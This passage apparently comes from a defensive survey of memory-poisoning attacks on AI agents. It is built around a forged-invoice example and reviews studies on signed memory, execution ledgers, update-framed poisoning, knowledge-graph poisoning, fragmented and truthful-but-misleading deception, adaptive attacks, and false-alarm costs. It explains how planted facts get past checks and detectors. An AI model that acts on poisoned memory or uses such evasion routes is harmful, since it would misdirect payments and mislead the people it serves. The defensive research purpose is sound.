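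This stopped every attack that wrote entries straight into the database, where 93–100% had succeeded before. Attackers who used the agent normally still succeeded 93–100% of the time, because the server signed their entries like any others. The forged invoice is an attack of this kind, since the assistant reads it and writes a note, which the server then signs. The signature proves that the note came through the assistant and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that Harrow Timber's account ends in 9052.

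Sharma adds the vote over random samples for this reason. In a test where an attacker's questions led the agent to write the false memories itself, signatures and voting together lowered the attack success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* also tested signatures as the only defence against its forged notes about completed safety checks. The attacker controlled a plugin with permission to write to memory, so the forged notes had valid signatures. On two GPT models the attack succeeded 99–100% of the time, the same as with no defence.

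The paper's own method relies instead on a ledger of the safety checks that the agent has actually carried out. Only the code that performs the checks can write to it. Each entry records the action and its subject, along with a code computed from that entry and the previous one, so tampering breaks the chain of codes. When the agent wants to skip a check because its memory records the check as done, a program searches the ledger for a matching entry about the same subject. If there is none, the agent has to do the check.

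None of 900 reworded forgeries succeeded across three models, and the program never blocked a skip that the ledger supported. Attackers who knew how the method worked also failed when they tried to forge a ledger entry without the key, rely on an entry about another subject, or argue that the subject was exempt from checking.

For the firm, the ledger would protect against a planted note saying that someone had already confirmed Harrow Timber's new account. It couldn't be used to check the claim that the account ends in 9052, because that claim isn't about anything the agent did. The bookkeeper's phone call to the supplier would count only if the software recorded it.

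Each entry also needs to specify exactly what was confirmed. If the firm confirmed account 4417 in January but the ledger recorded only that it had confirmed Harrow Timber's account, that entry would let the assistant skip the check on account 9052 in June. Including the account number would prevent this. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* notes that entries never expire by default and recommends an expiry date wherever the underlying facts can change. The method protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to the ledger, so an unconnected payment routine would still rely on whatever the memory contained.

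## When does a check against trusted facts fail?

A check against trusted facts can give a wrong answer even when the assistant never confuses similar names, such as Harrow Tools and Harrow Timber. The trusted facts might not cover the claim, or they might be outdated or false. Several claims can also mislead in combination even if none of them conflicts with a trusted fact.

### Claims that fit equally well

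Suppose an invoice in Pell Joinery's name gives an account ending 6120, and the firm has no trusted account number for that supplier. The account could belong to Pell Joinery or to a thief. A check that uses only the claim and the trusted facts can't determine which, for much the same reason that a content filter can't judge truth from wording alone.

1. The check's verdict depends only on the claim and the trusted facts. If the check involves chance, the probability of each verdict depends only on them.
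2. An honest invoice and a forged one can make exactly the same claim.
3. The trusted facts are the same in both cases, because the firm recorded them before the invoice arrived and none of them bears on who holds the account.
4. The check therefore accepts the claim with the same probability whether it is true or false.

If this probability is *d*, the check wrongly accepts a share *d* of false claims and wrongly rejects a share 1 − *d* of true ones, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Returning "unknown" avoids both errors but doesn't tell the bookkeeper whether to pay.

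The third premise is the one most likely to be wrong. The firm may have recorded that Pell Joinery is based in Leeds, for example, and an account at a foreign bank would then fit less well than a British one. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a version of the argument that allows for partial evidence:

false acceptance rate + false rejection rate ≥ 1 − δ

δ measures how much the evidence differs between genuine and false claims when the attacker imitates genuine ones as closely as possible. It runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If δ is 0.3, a check that accepts 20% of this attacker's false claims must reject at least 50% of genuine ones. Hossain and colleagues apply this limit to rules that use only the new claim's channel and the time since anything last supported the old belief, but their proof covers any fixed body of evidence.

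An attacker can also search for claims that are consistent with the trusted facts. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes a framework in which language models write supporting evidence for false claims. A reviewing model flags any evidence that conflicts with widely known facts, and the framework rewrites it to remove the conflict while keeping the misleading story. A check against those facts would find no mismatch in the result.

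### Evidence that can break the tie

More evidence helps only if it would differ between the true case and the false one.

| Added evidence | Why it can separate the cases | When the tie remains |
|---|---|---|
| The claim's source | A thief can send an email but can't write to the firm's supplier register | Honest and forged notices both arrive by email, or the attacker launders the claim through a trusted tool |
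| An outside record | The bank's records show who holds the account | The record is out of date, or the attacker can change it |
| Confirmation | Pell Joinery knows its own account number | The bookkeeper uses the phone number on the forged invoice |

Hossain and colleagues also work out when it is worth asking someone. Suppose genuine and false claims are equally common and δ is 0.3 for the attacker the firm faces. The best rule that never asks is then wrong 35% of the time, which is half of 1 − 0.3. If the burden of asking is equivalent to 0.05 wrong decisions and the answer is wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss is 0.15 rather than 0.35, so asking is clearly better.

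This calculation assumes that the attacker can't influence the person's answer and that the person is equally likely to be wrong about genuine and false claims. A bookkeeper who confirms whatever number is on the invoice breaks both assumptions, because a forger can choose that number and the bookkeeper will be wrong only about forged invoices.

### When the supplier really changes banks

If Harrow Timber really moves to an account ending in 9052, its notice won't match 4417, just as the thief's invoice didn't. The firm could respond in four ways.

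| Response | If the change is genuine | If the notice is forged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the new number | Payments go to the old account, which may be closed | The money is safe |
| Overwrite the old number | Payments go to the right account | The thief receives the money, and the memory no longer holds the true number |
| Keep both numbers with dates | The assistant still has to choose one | The assistant may choose the thief's number, but the firm can restore the old one |
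| Confirm through a separate channel | Payments go to the right account after a delay | The firm discovers the fraud before it pays |

Keeping both numbers preserves the evidence but postpones the decision, and an assistant that prefers the number with the later date will pay the thief. Only confirmation has a good outcome in both columns, provided that the bookkeeper uses contact details recorded before the notice arrived.

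Hossain and colleagues tested similar policies on user preferences. Their benchmark consists of synthetic conversation histories in which users change their minds, joke or make typos, and attackers plant false preferences. The test set has 480 histories, with 132 genuine changes and 192 poisoning attempts. The table shows how often, in percentages, attacks altered the assistant's responses and the assistant followed genuine changes.

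| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent entries | 51.6 | 85.7 |
| Keep the full history | 42.6 | 73.4 |
| Replace the old entry but keep a version history | 34.8 | 81.5 |
| Reject everything that doesn't come from the user | 20.0 | 74.1 |
| CAPTURE | 11.5 | 83.5 |

CAPTURE is a trained system that can keep the old belief, add a new one, limit a belief to one context, revise it, quarantine the claim or ask the user. It beat the source rule on both measures because it also uses the history of the user's preferences. Much of its advantage over the simple policies came from training on labelled examples, since a simpler model with the same training reached 15.9% and 82.1%.

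These results may not apply to bank details. Earlier conversations often contain signs that a person's preferences are changing, but Harrow Timber's old invoices probably contain no sign that it is about to change banks.

The source rule was also weak against attacks in which the user had pasted the attacker's text into the conversation. It let through 43.6% of these, but only 4.8% of attacks that arrived as instructions in outside content. CAPTURE let through 17.5% and 7.0%, respectively.

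### False claims presented as updates

Memories have to accept change, and an attacker can exploit this. *KEPo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on systems that build a knowledge graph from collected documents and use it to answer questions. The attack states the true fact and presents the false one as a later development. For example, a forged notice would say that Harrow Timber used to take payment into 4417 but now uses a different account.

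The link to the true fact helps the system retrieve the false one, and the later date makes the model more likely to treat it as current. The table compares the attack's success rate, averaged over three datasets, with that of the best earlier attack tested. Local search looks for individual entities and relations, while global search ranks whole groups of related entries.

| System | KEPo (%) | Best earlier attack (%) |
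|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, local search | 72.2 | 54.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 31.7 | 18.7 |
| LightRAG, local search | 65.3 | 57.8 |
| LightRAG, global search | 50.3 | 42.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.7 | 52.4 |
| Plain document retrieval | 79.8 | 79.9 |

The story of change made the attack much more successful when the system retrieved from a graph. On one dataset with LightRAG, removing the story lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 36.6% for local search and from 50.7% to 29.3% for global search. The story gave no advantage with plain document retrieval, where simpler attacks already worked about 80% of the time.

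Chen and colleagues tried rewording the user's question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanning that text for suspicious patterns. None of these three defences lowered the attack's success rate by more than 0.6 percentage points, which isn't surprising because the attack contains no instructions.

The KEPo paper did not test a comparison with trusted values. A check that accepts updates automatically would probably fail against KEPo, because the attack presents its false fact as an update. A check that holds every new account number until someone confirms it would still detect that the new number, 9052, differs from the trusted one, 4417, however convincing the story.

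### When the trusted facts are false

A check can also work as designed and still give the wrong verdict if someone has corrupted the trusted facts it uses. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a knowledge graph of about 42 million nodes, which AI agents query to answer questions about a large body of software.

In one demonstration, the researchers added three nodes to the graph to make it look as if a function made user input safe before it reached a database. No such function existed. Before the change, an agent correctly reported that it could not confirm any protection against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in user input. Afterwards, it reasoned soundly from the false facts and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated.

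To do this, an attacker needs permission to write to the graph. In the system tested, agents connected through a shared database session, so any logged-in session could change the data.

To compare models, the researchers used a query tool that returned the same false data every time, then repeated the test with a live database and got consistent results. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times each. When asked directly whether the risk was mitigated, the models accepted the false claim in all 269 valid trials. In six of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim but added caveats; if those six don't count as acceptances, its rate was 80%. The attack also succeeded in all 270 trials of a second scenario, which involved a fake new version of a software package.

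Other conditions, tested on three of the models, gave very different results.

| Condition | Trials in which the model trusted the false data |
|---|---|
| An open-ended request to analyse security | 3.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), 6.9% (GPT-5-mini), 55.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Entries with obviously suspicious names | 0% |
| Entries with plausible names but other warning signs | 15.0% to 31.6% |
| Entries that recommend obviously insecure code | 0% to 20% |
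| A second tool showing that the function doesn't exist | 0% (Claude and Gemini), 25% (GPT-5-mini) |

The 100% figure therefore applies when the entries are convincing, the question is direct and there is no second source. A check against trusted facts, which looks up one value and compares it, meets roughly these conditions. How the data arrives can also matter. GPT-5.1 always relied on the false data when it came from a tool, but never when it was part of the user's message.

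A record of earlier values let agents notice when an attacker had recently created a node. But when the researchers altered an existing node's properties and showed the models both versions, three models still accepted the new one in 96.6% to 100% of trials. Properties change often in software development, so the models treated the change as a normal update. The same assumption could help a thief who changed 4417 to 9052 in the accounting system.

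Telling the models to verify tool results independently had no effect. Asking them to review their evidence critically made them doubt true data exactly as often as false data, in 73.3% to 100% of trials depending on the model. The second tool worked much better and would require an attacker to corrupt two independent systems, but Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran only ten trials per model, and the tool's answer was unusually clear. Giving agents read-only access prevents them from changing the graph, but an attacker might still get in through an administrator or the data import process.

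Checking the record for tampering addresses a narrower problem. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested a defence that computes a short code from the stored conversation history and recomputes it later. It detected all 126 alterations for each model with no false alarms. As they point out, a matching code proves that the history is what the system stored, not that it is correct. If a thief tricks a clerk into entering 9052, the code will match the false entry.

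### Claims that mislead only in combination

Suppose the assistant reads three statements in different documents over several weeks, and the firm's trusted facts include Harrow Timber's account and its orders.

| Statement | Relevant trusted fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Northway Services now collects Harrow Timber's invoices | None | Unknown |
| Northway Services takes payment into an account ending 9052 | None | Unknown |
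| Harrow Timber's June order comes to £2,400 | The firm's order record | Agrees |

No statement gives a new value for Harrow Timber's payment account, so the check never finds a mismatch with 4417. If the assistant stores and retrieves all three statements, it may send £2,400 to 9052. The first statement is false but not suspicious in itself, because companies often hire others to collect payment on their invoices.

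Giovanny and colleagues prove that checking fragments separately can miss a harmful conclusion that emerges only when they are combined. They also cite a study in which such attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time with six fragments and 43.8% with two. Having a language model audit each record reduced success by only 3.7%.

The write-time check that Gao and colleagues tested did better, cutting the success rate of combined attacks by more than half. The attacks they tested may be easier to detect because a single fragment can still contain a suspicious detail, such as an attacker's web address. But a combined attack also works only if the system retrieves every fragment. With write-time defences in place, 38.59% of combined attacks got their fragments into memory but failed because the system didn't retrieve them all. When it did, the attack took effect 83.6% of the time. Ranking memories by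 the reliability of their source lowered the success rate of combined attacks from 51.73% to 17.04%, but lowered the rate for single-record attacks only from 45.37% to 43.70%.

Checking every combination of entries in advance is impractical, because a store of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The firm could instead check the conclusion when the assistant is about to act on it. Before the June payment, a program would look up which account the firm trusts for Harrow Timber's invoices, find 4417 and stop the payment to 9052. This works only if the program connects the payment with the supplier who issued the invoice, not just with Northway Services.

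### True claims selected to mislead

A set of memories can mislead even when every claim in it is true. Suppose Harrow Timber has made 40 deliveries to the firm and three were late. A rival supplier sends an email that accurately describes those three. The check compares each one with the delivery log and returns "agrees" three times. Months later, the bookkeeper asks whether Harrow Timber is reliable. The assistant retrieves the three memories and answers that the company's deliveries are usually late, although 37 of the 40 were on time.

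The trusted log contained the answer, but the check compared it only with the individual claims, not the conclusion. The check could have caught the error by comparing "usually late" with the total of 3 in 40. That only works if the firm has a complete record, which is unlikely for most questions about the outside world.

*Lying with Truths* (2026) tested this kind of deception with a dataset based on real rumours. Coordinated agents posted only truthful fragments, chosen and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. Across 14 model families, the attack succeeded up to 74.4% of the time on proprietary models and 70.6% on open-weight ones. Other models that judged the victims' conclusions were also deceived over 60% of the time.

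A later study, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), distinguishes whether each fragment is true, what the fragments together establish, and what the model accepts. Its monitor treats a conclusion as grounded only if a single accurate post guarantees that it is true. This rule would reject the false conclusion that Harrow Timber is usually late, but also the true conclusion that it is usually on time, because no single delivery can prove either.

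### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the success rates above come from attacks that researchers did not tailor to a particular defence, and such tests can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its rules). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

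A published rate therefore applies only to the attacks the researchers tried, and a determined attacker may do much better. The 90% figure doesn't transfer directly to checks against trusted facts, because none of the defences described in the study compares claims with trusted entries.

Hossain and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on memory. Their attacker had CAPTURE's weights and searched for wordings it would accept, which raised the attack's success rate from 11.5% to 24.7%. Against a simple rule that rejects everything not from the user, the success rate barely changed, from 20.0% to 22.1%. CAPTURE lost its security advantage over this fixed rule, which gives an attacker no score to optimise against.

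An exact comparison of account numbers is equally strong, since no rewording makes 9052 equal 4417. An attacker who knows about the comparison would more likely avoid it, for example by sending an invoice in the name of a supplier whose account number the firm has never recorded.

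## What do these defences cost when nobody is attacking?

A check on the bookkeeping assistant's memory has to examine everything the assistant stores, and nearly all of it is harmless. If the check holds back a genuine invoice, the firm loses time, whether or not a thief ever sends a forged one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose attackers plant 1 in every 10,000 writes to memory, and a check catches 80% of the planted writes. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless writes, which is PromptArmor's false positive rate on MPBench. Out of a million writes, 100 are planted and the check catches 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless writes, so only 80 of its 10,079 alarms, or about 0.8%, are real.

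The share of alarms that are real is called precision:

precision = *πd* ÷ (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the share of writes that attackers planted, *d* is the share of planted writes that the check catches, and *f* is the check's false positive rate.

| Planted writes | Planted writes caught | Harmless writes flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
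| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.01% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 1% | 45% |

Catching every planted write barely changes the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% raises it to nearly half. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that detects network break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Based on research on industrial plant operators, he expected most people to stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

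Tests of detectors often understate the problem of false alarms because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors scored 0.879 at ranking attacks above harmless sessions, where 0.5 is chance, but with attacks in 2% of sessions it would raise about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught.

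The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, and the true rate for planted facts is unknown. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined 9,676 web pages that contained injected instructions, but we can infer little from that count about how common plain false statements are. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites, so the rate probably also depends on what an assistant reads.

The false positive rate varies too. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that did almost perfectly on data like its training data. It wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related topics that they had chosen as a hard test.

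A firm can reduce false alarms by checking fewer claims. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks should make up a larger share of cases. Suppose 20 suppliers change banks in a year and a thief sends one forged notice. Comparing the notices with trusted account numbers would flag all 21, so under 5% of the alarms would be real. The firm could still make 21 phone calls a year to check them, but it couldn't call about every new memory.

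### Four defences on harmless conversations

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what defences cost without an attacker. The test used five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about past chats, each cut to 150 turns. Mem0 stored memories from them, and a small Gemini model answered 255 questions, using the ten most similar memories for each. Bhowmik ran every set-up three times on each conversation, with four defences:

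- **Sanitisation** blocks turns that match any of eight patterns typical of injections.
- **Provenance checking** blocks turns that didn't come from the user.
- **Anomaly detection** asks a language model whether each turn looks suspicious before Mem0 stores anything from it.
- **The read-time check** asks a language model whether to trust each retrieved memory, without showing it the question or the original conversation.

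| Defence | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Harmless material withheld | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | None | 0% |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 | None | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| Read-time check | +0.6 | 2.2% of memories judged | 3.0% |
| All four | +4.7 | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories judged | 4.5% |

Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, but the 95% intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The gains of 4.7 points are weak evidence of a benefit, because blocking one turn changed which memories Mem0 extracted from later turns. Differences between memory stores could have a large effect by themselves, since accuracy on one conversation rose by 9 points with provenance checking even though it had blocked nothing.

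The read-time check also withheld more evidence than the accuracy figures suggest. It judged ten memories for each question, so dropping 2.2% of them affected 14.9% of the questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of the dropped memories, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. Only two of the 50 had content that justified dropping them. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the model answered correctly without the defence and wrongly with it.

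The damage could be greater for a fact stored only once, such as Harrow Timber's account number. Bhowmik suggests including the question and the original turn in the check's input. This would use more tokens, and Bhowmik hasn't tested it.

The study can't show how provenance checking affects ordinary use. LoCoMo doesn't record where its turns came from, so the program treated them all as the user's and the check was never triggered. At a firm, the same rule would block every supplier's invoice. Bhowmik also didn't test a defence based on comparison with trusted facts or run any attacks, so the results don't show which defence protects enough to justify its drawbacks.

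Results from one small model may not apply to others. An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the read-time check, but 2.9 of those points came from using a different model to answer the questions. Defences can also reduce performance far more than these did. Bhowmik cites a test on AgentDojo in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

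### When honest facts come from outside

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured the drawbacks of provenance checks on a simulated office assistant. Over 60 sessions, 15 genuine details that the assistant needed, such as suppliers' payout accounts, arrived only in outside documents. In one set-up, the model saw a label on each memory showing whether its source was trusted. In another, a program also required the user's confirmation before an action could use a value from an untrusted source.

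The table shows the percentage of requests each model completed correctly without involving the user, with no attacker present. The last column gives the number of confirmation prompts the program raised per 100 requests.

| Model | No defence | Labels only | Labels enforced | Prompts when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 86 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 75 | 86 | 0.0 |
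| GPT-6 Luna | 95 | 82 | 86 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98 | 90 | 86 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 70 | 86 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89 | 75 | 86 | 0.0 |

All six models reached 86% with enforcement because 15 of the 105 requests were each the first to depend on a particular outside fact. Each of these required one exchange with the user, after which the system stored the value as the user's own statement. Using the fact again required no further exchange, so the number of exchanges grows with the number of outside facts an assistant relies on. The Claude and Gemini models asked the user themselves, while Llama tried to use the untrusted value, which triggered a prompt.

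The cautious models did worse with labels alone than with labels and enforcement. Without enforcement, the system merged the user's answers with untrusted entries on the same topic and treated the merged entries as untrusted, so the models asked for the same details again. Enforcement included a rule against such merging.

The 86% depends on the invented workload and on a simulated user who always knew the right answer. A firm that learns most of its facts from suppliers' emails would have to confirm more facts. Even without any defence, GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents, and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved only three.

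### Do people read the prompts?

A confirmation step protects the firm only if the bookkeeper notices false values. No attack succeeded on any model when Motwani's simulated user never approved a false value. When the user approved half of the false values, attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time on Llama and 4.0% on GPT-6.1 Terra.

Real people may be more careless than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic published the results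 to support replacing these prompts with an automated check.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

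People also tend to miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Searching an image differs from checking an account number, but real alarms would be even rarer for the bookkeeper.

With 100 memory writes a day and the 1% false positive rate from the first example, the bookkeeper would see about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every 125 days. If the bookkeeper recognized real alarms only as often as Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, 13.6% of the time, the check and the bookkeeper together would stop only about 11% of planted writes (0.80 × 0.136).

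Reducing the number of approval prompts doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action individually, while another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

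The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from simulations that assume a certain pattern of fatigue that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter.

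Whether people review a prompt carefully probably also depends on its content. Anthropic reports that its users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. The gap suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex, though plans may also be wrong more often. A useful prompt about Harrow Timber would show 4417 beside 9052, give an email as the source of the new number, and include the phone number already on file. None of these studies tested a prompt like that.

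### What a fair evaluation would report

Attack success rate is a poor measure by itself because a defence that deletes every memory would reduce it to zero. Karunanidhi therefore also reports "utility retained", the accuracy of a memory under attack as a share of its normal accuracy. In the poisoning experiment, this was 35% without a trust term (0.300 ÷ 0.850) and 56% with the corrected weights. The measure reflects damage from any cause, including a defence that hides genuine evidence.

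A system can perform well at tasks even when its memory is damaged. Yang and colleagues found that poisoning left task performance largely intact but made three of five systems worse at recalling genuine conversations. A fair evaluation would therefore measure task performance and recall separately.

| Figure to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate, including attacks adapted to the defence | Shows how much protection the defence gives |
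| False positive rate on ordinary and on difficult harmless text | Shows how often the defence obstructs normal use |
| Precision at several plausible attack rates | Shows how many alarms would be real |
| Accuracy with and without the defence when nobody attacks | Shows whether answers get worse |
| Share of questions that lose a relevant memory | Reveals losses that accuracy can hide |
| Prompts per task, and how often real users approve false claims | Shows whether confirmation works |
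| Extra tokens and delay | Shows the running cost |

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports both the false-alarm rate for individual texts and the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm. The second figure can be much higher than the first. If an assistant reads 50 documents during a task and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 39%.

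Tests also need enough harmless examples. Showing with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 representative harmless examples with no false alarms. Bhowmik's sanitisation filter raised no false alarms on 750 different turns, which only rules out rates above about 0.4%. If 1 in 10,000 writes were planted and the filter caught 80% of them, a false positive rate of 0.4% would mean that about 98% of its alarms were false.

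## How can harm be limited once a false fact is stored?

Suppose the forged invoice passed every check in March, and the assistant's memory now lists Harrow Timber's account number as ending in 9052. Nobody at the firm has noticed. Whether the thief gets paid in June depends on what the assistant is allowed to do with an account number from memory.

### Limits on acting from memory

*Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*, an article by Zep, which makes a graph memory of the same name, recommends never letting a remembered value authorise an action. The assistant can propose a payment because of something in its memory, but a separate program fetches the account number from the official supplier record and pays that account. Likewise, a remembered statement can't grant a permission or waive a confirmation.

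In the example, the money would go to 4417 whatever the memory contained. This lookup is simpler than Louck's design, which requires tracing the number to the memory that supplied it. If Harrow Timber really changes banks, someone has to update the accounting system before any money can go to the new account.

The article reports no tests of this rule, but other results suggest that it would prevent a lot of harm. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed planted content through 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. On average, the content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and influenced the agent's decisions in 53.7%, and the complete attack, including a harmful consequence, succeeded in 50.3%. Once the content had influenced a decision, the agent usually acted on it.

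A limit that only blocks dangerous-looking actions may achieve much less. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave agents tools and a memory containing an outdated, permissive policy. The agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs. A guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands left this rate unchanged because it didn't classify most of the harmful actions as dangerous. A payment to 9052 wouldn't look dangerous either, but the lookup still works because it replaces the number whether or not it looks suspicious.

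Some harms remain. The assistant could take a false amount from memory, so the program should look up the amount too. As with Louck's design, the bookkeeper could still get the false number from the assistant and pay by hand. Bad advice is harder to prevent, because it needs no action by the assistant and often concerns things that no official record covers. If someone plants a claim that Harrow Timber is close to bankruptcy, the firm might cancel its orders with Harrow. To stop harms like these, the firm has to find and remove the false entry.

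### Finding the responsible entry

If the bookkeeper spots a payment to 9052, they can start by searching the memory for that number, which finds exact copies but would miss a note that says only "use the new account". Activity logs may not help much either. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that a log of tool calls shows what an agent did and when, but not which memory led to which action.

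*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows how an investigation can attribute a failure to the model when a planted document caused it. The researchers placed a document that looked like company policy in a memory shared by three agents that prepare reports. It led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibited. The researchers then applied three existing methods for explaining agent failures to 64 such cases. One method attributed the failure to the model in all 64 cases, another attributed it to the model in 32 and the memory in 32, and the third gave an ambiguous result every time. A firm that trusted the first method might retrain its model and leave the document in place.

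Their own method, counterfactual composition testing, works by removing entries:

1. Run the agents three times with the full memory. If the harm doesn't occur in at least two runs, stop, because there is nothing stable to explain.
2. Rank the entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the top entry, run the agents three more times and see whether the harm disappears.
4. If it doesn't, put the entry back and try the next one.

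The suspect is the first entry whose removal stops the harm. This test doesn't depend on the entry's wording, so it can flag the document even though it reads like a genuine policy.

Ahad and colleagues tested this on 25 attack scenarios, built from eight planted entries, and 14 harmless ones. It identified the planted entry in 21 of the attack scenarios. The reported 87.5% is a detection rate, not overall accuracy, and excludes one scenario in which the harm didn't recur (21 ÷ 24). There were no false alarms, but with only 14 harmless scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%. These results come from the sixth round of testing, after the researchers changed the voting procedure and replaced one entry. In earlier rounds, the method found 76% to 84% of the planted entries with at most one false alarm, so the changes probably didn't inflate the results much.

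In the other three scenarios, one model kept including patient identifiers after the researchers removed the document. The researchers attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had accumulated in the memory.

Removing one entry at a time also fails when several planted entries support the same falsehood, because the remaining entries still cause the harm. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines removal tests with a search for entries that contradict similar ones. In tests of MINJA attacks against three models, deleting the entries that the removal test ranked highest still left attack success rates of 28% to 48.3%. The combined method reduced the rate to zero in five of six settings and to 10% in the sixth.

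That success depended on how the signals were weighted. With the other weights tested, attacks still succeeded 19% to 43% of the time. The method also failed when planted entries made up too much of the memory. On question answering, it worked at 20%, but at 25% attacks succeeded 40% to 70% of the time. Tan and colleagues suggest that restoring an earlier state may work better at that point.

### The Retrieval-Coverage Dilemma

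Ahad and colleagues also propose a way to find planted documents before they do harm. To influence all three agents, a document must come up in response to three quite different queries, whereas the researchers expect a genuine policy to come up for only one. They measure this with a coverage score:

coverage(*m*) = Σ *d*(*qᵢ*, *qⱼ*) · *r*ᵢⱼ(*m*) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)], summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

Here *n* is the number of queries, *d* is the cosine distance between two of them (from 0 to 2), and *r*ᵢⱼ(*m*) is 1 if both retrieve document *m* and 0 otherwise. The 18 planted documents tested scored between 1.48 and 1.54, and eight harmless ones scored zero. The detector flags any document that scores above 1.4848.

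The Retrieval-Coverage Dilemma is the claim that an attacker can't escape this detector without weakening the attack. The formal version is that a document rewritten to score below the threshold can't succeed more often than the original, and can only do equally well if the original was already ineffective. According to the abstract, the paper proves this, but the appendix proves only a different theorem. The paper supports this one with an informal argument and an experiment.

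The informal argument is reasonable for an attack that needs all three agents, because a document that fewer agents retrieve will usually influence fewer of them. But an attack that reaches fewer agents can still be harmful. If only two of the three queries retrieve a document, the formula gives it at most 0.67, far below the threshold, and the paper lists documents like this that still put prohibited identifiers in reports. The firm could lower the threshold, but a document that reaches only one agent would still score zero, like the harmless ones. The thief needs 9052 to come up only when someone pays Harrow Timber, so a narrow entry works just as well. Ahad and colleagues also acknowledge that several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent, could evade the detector.

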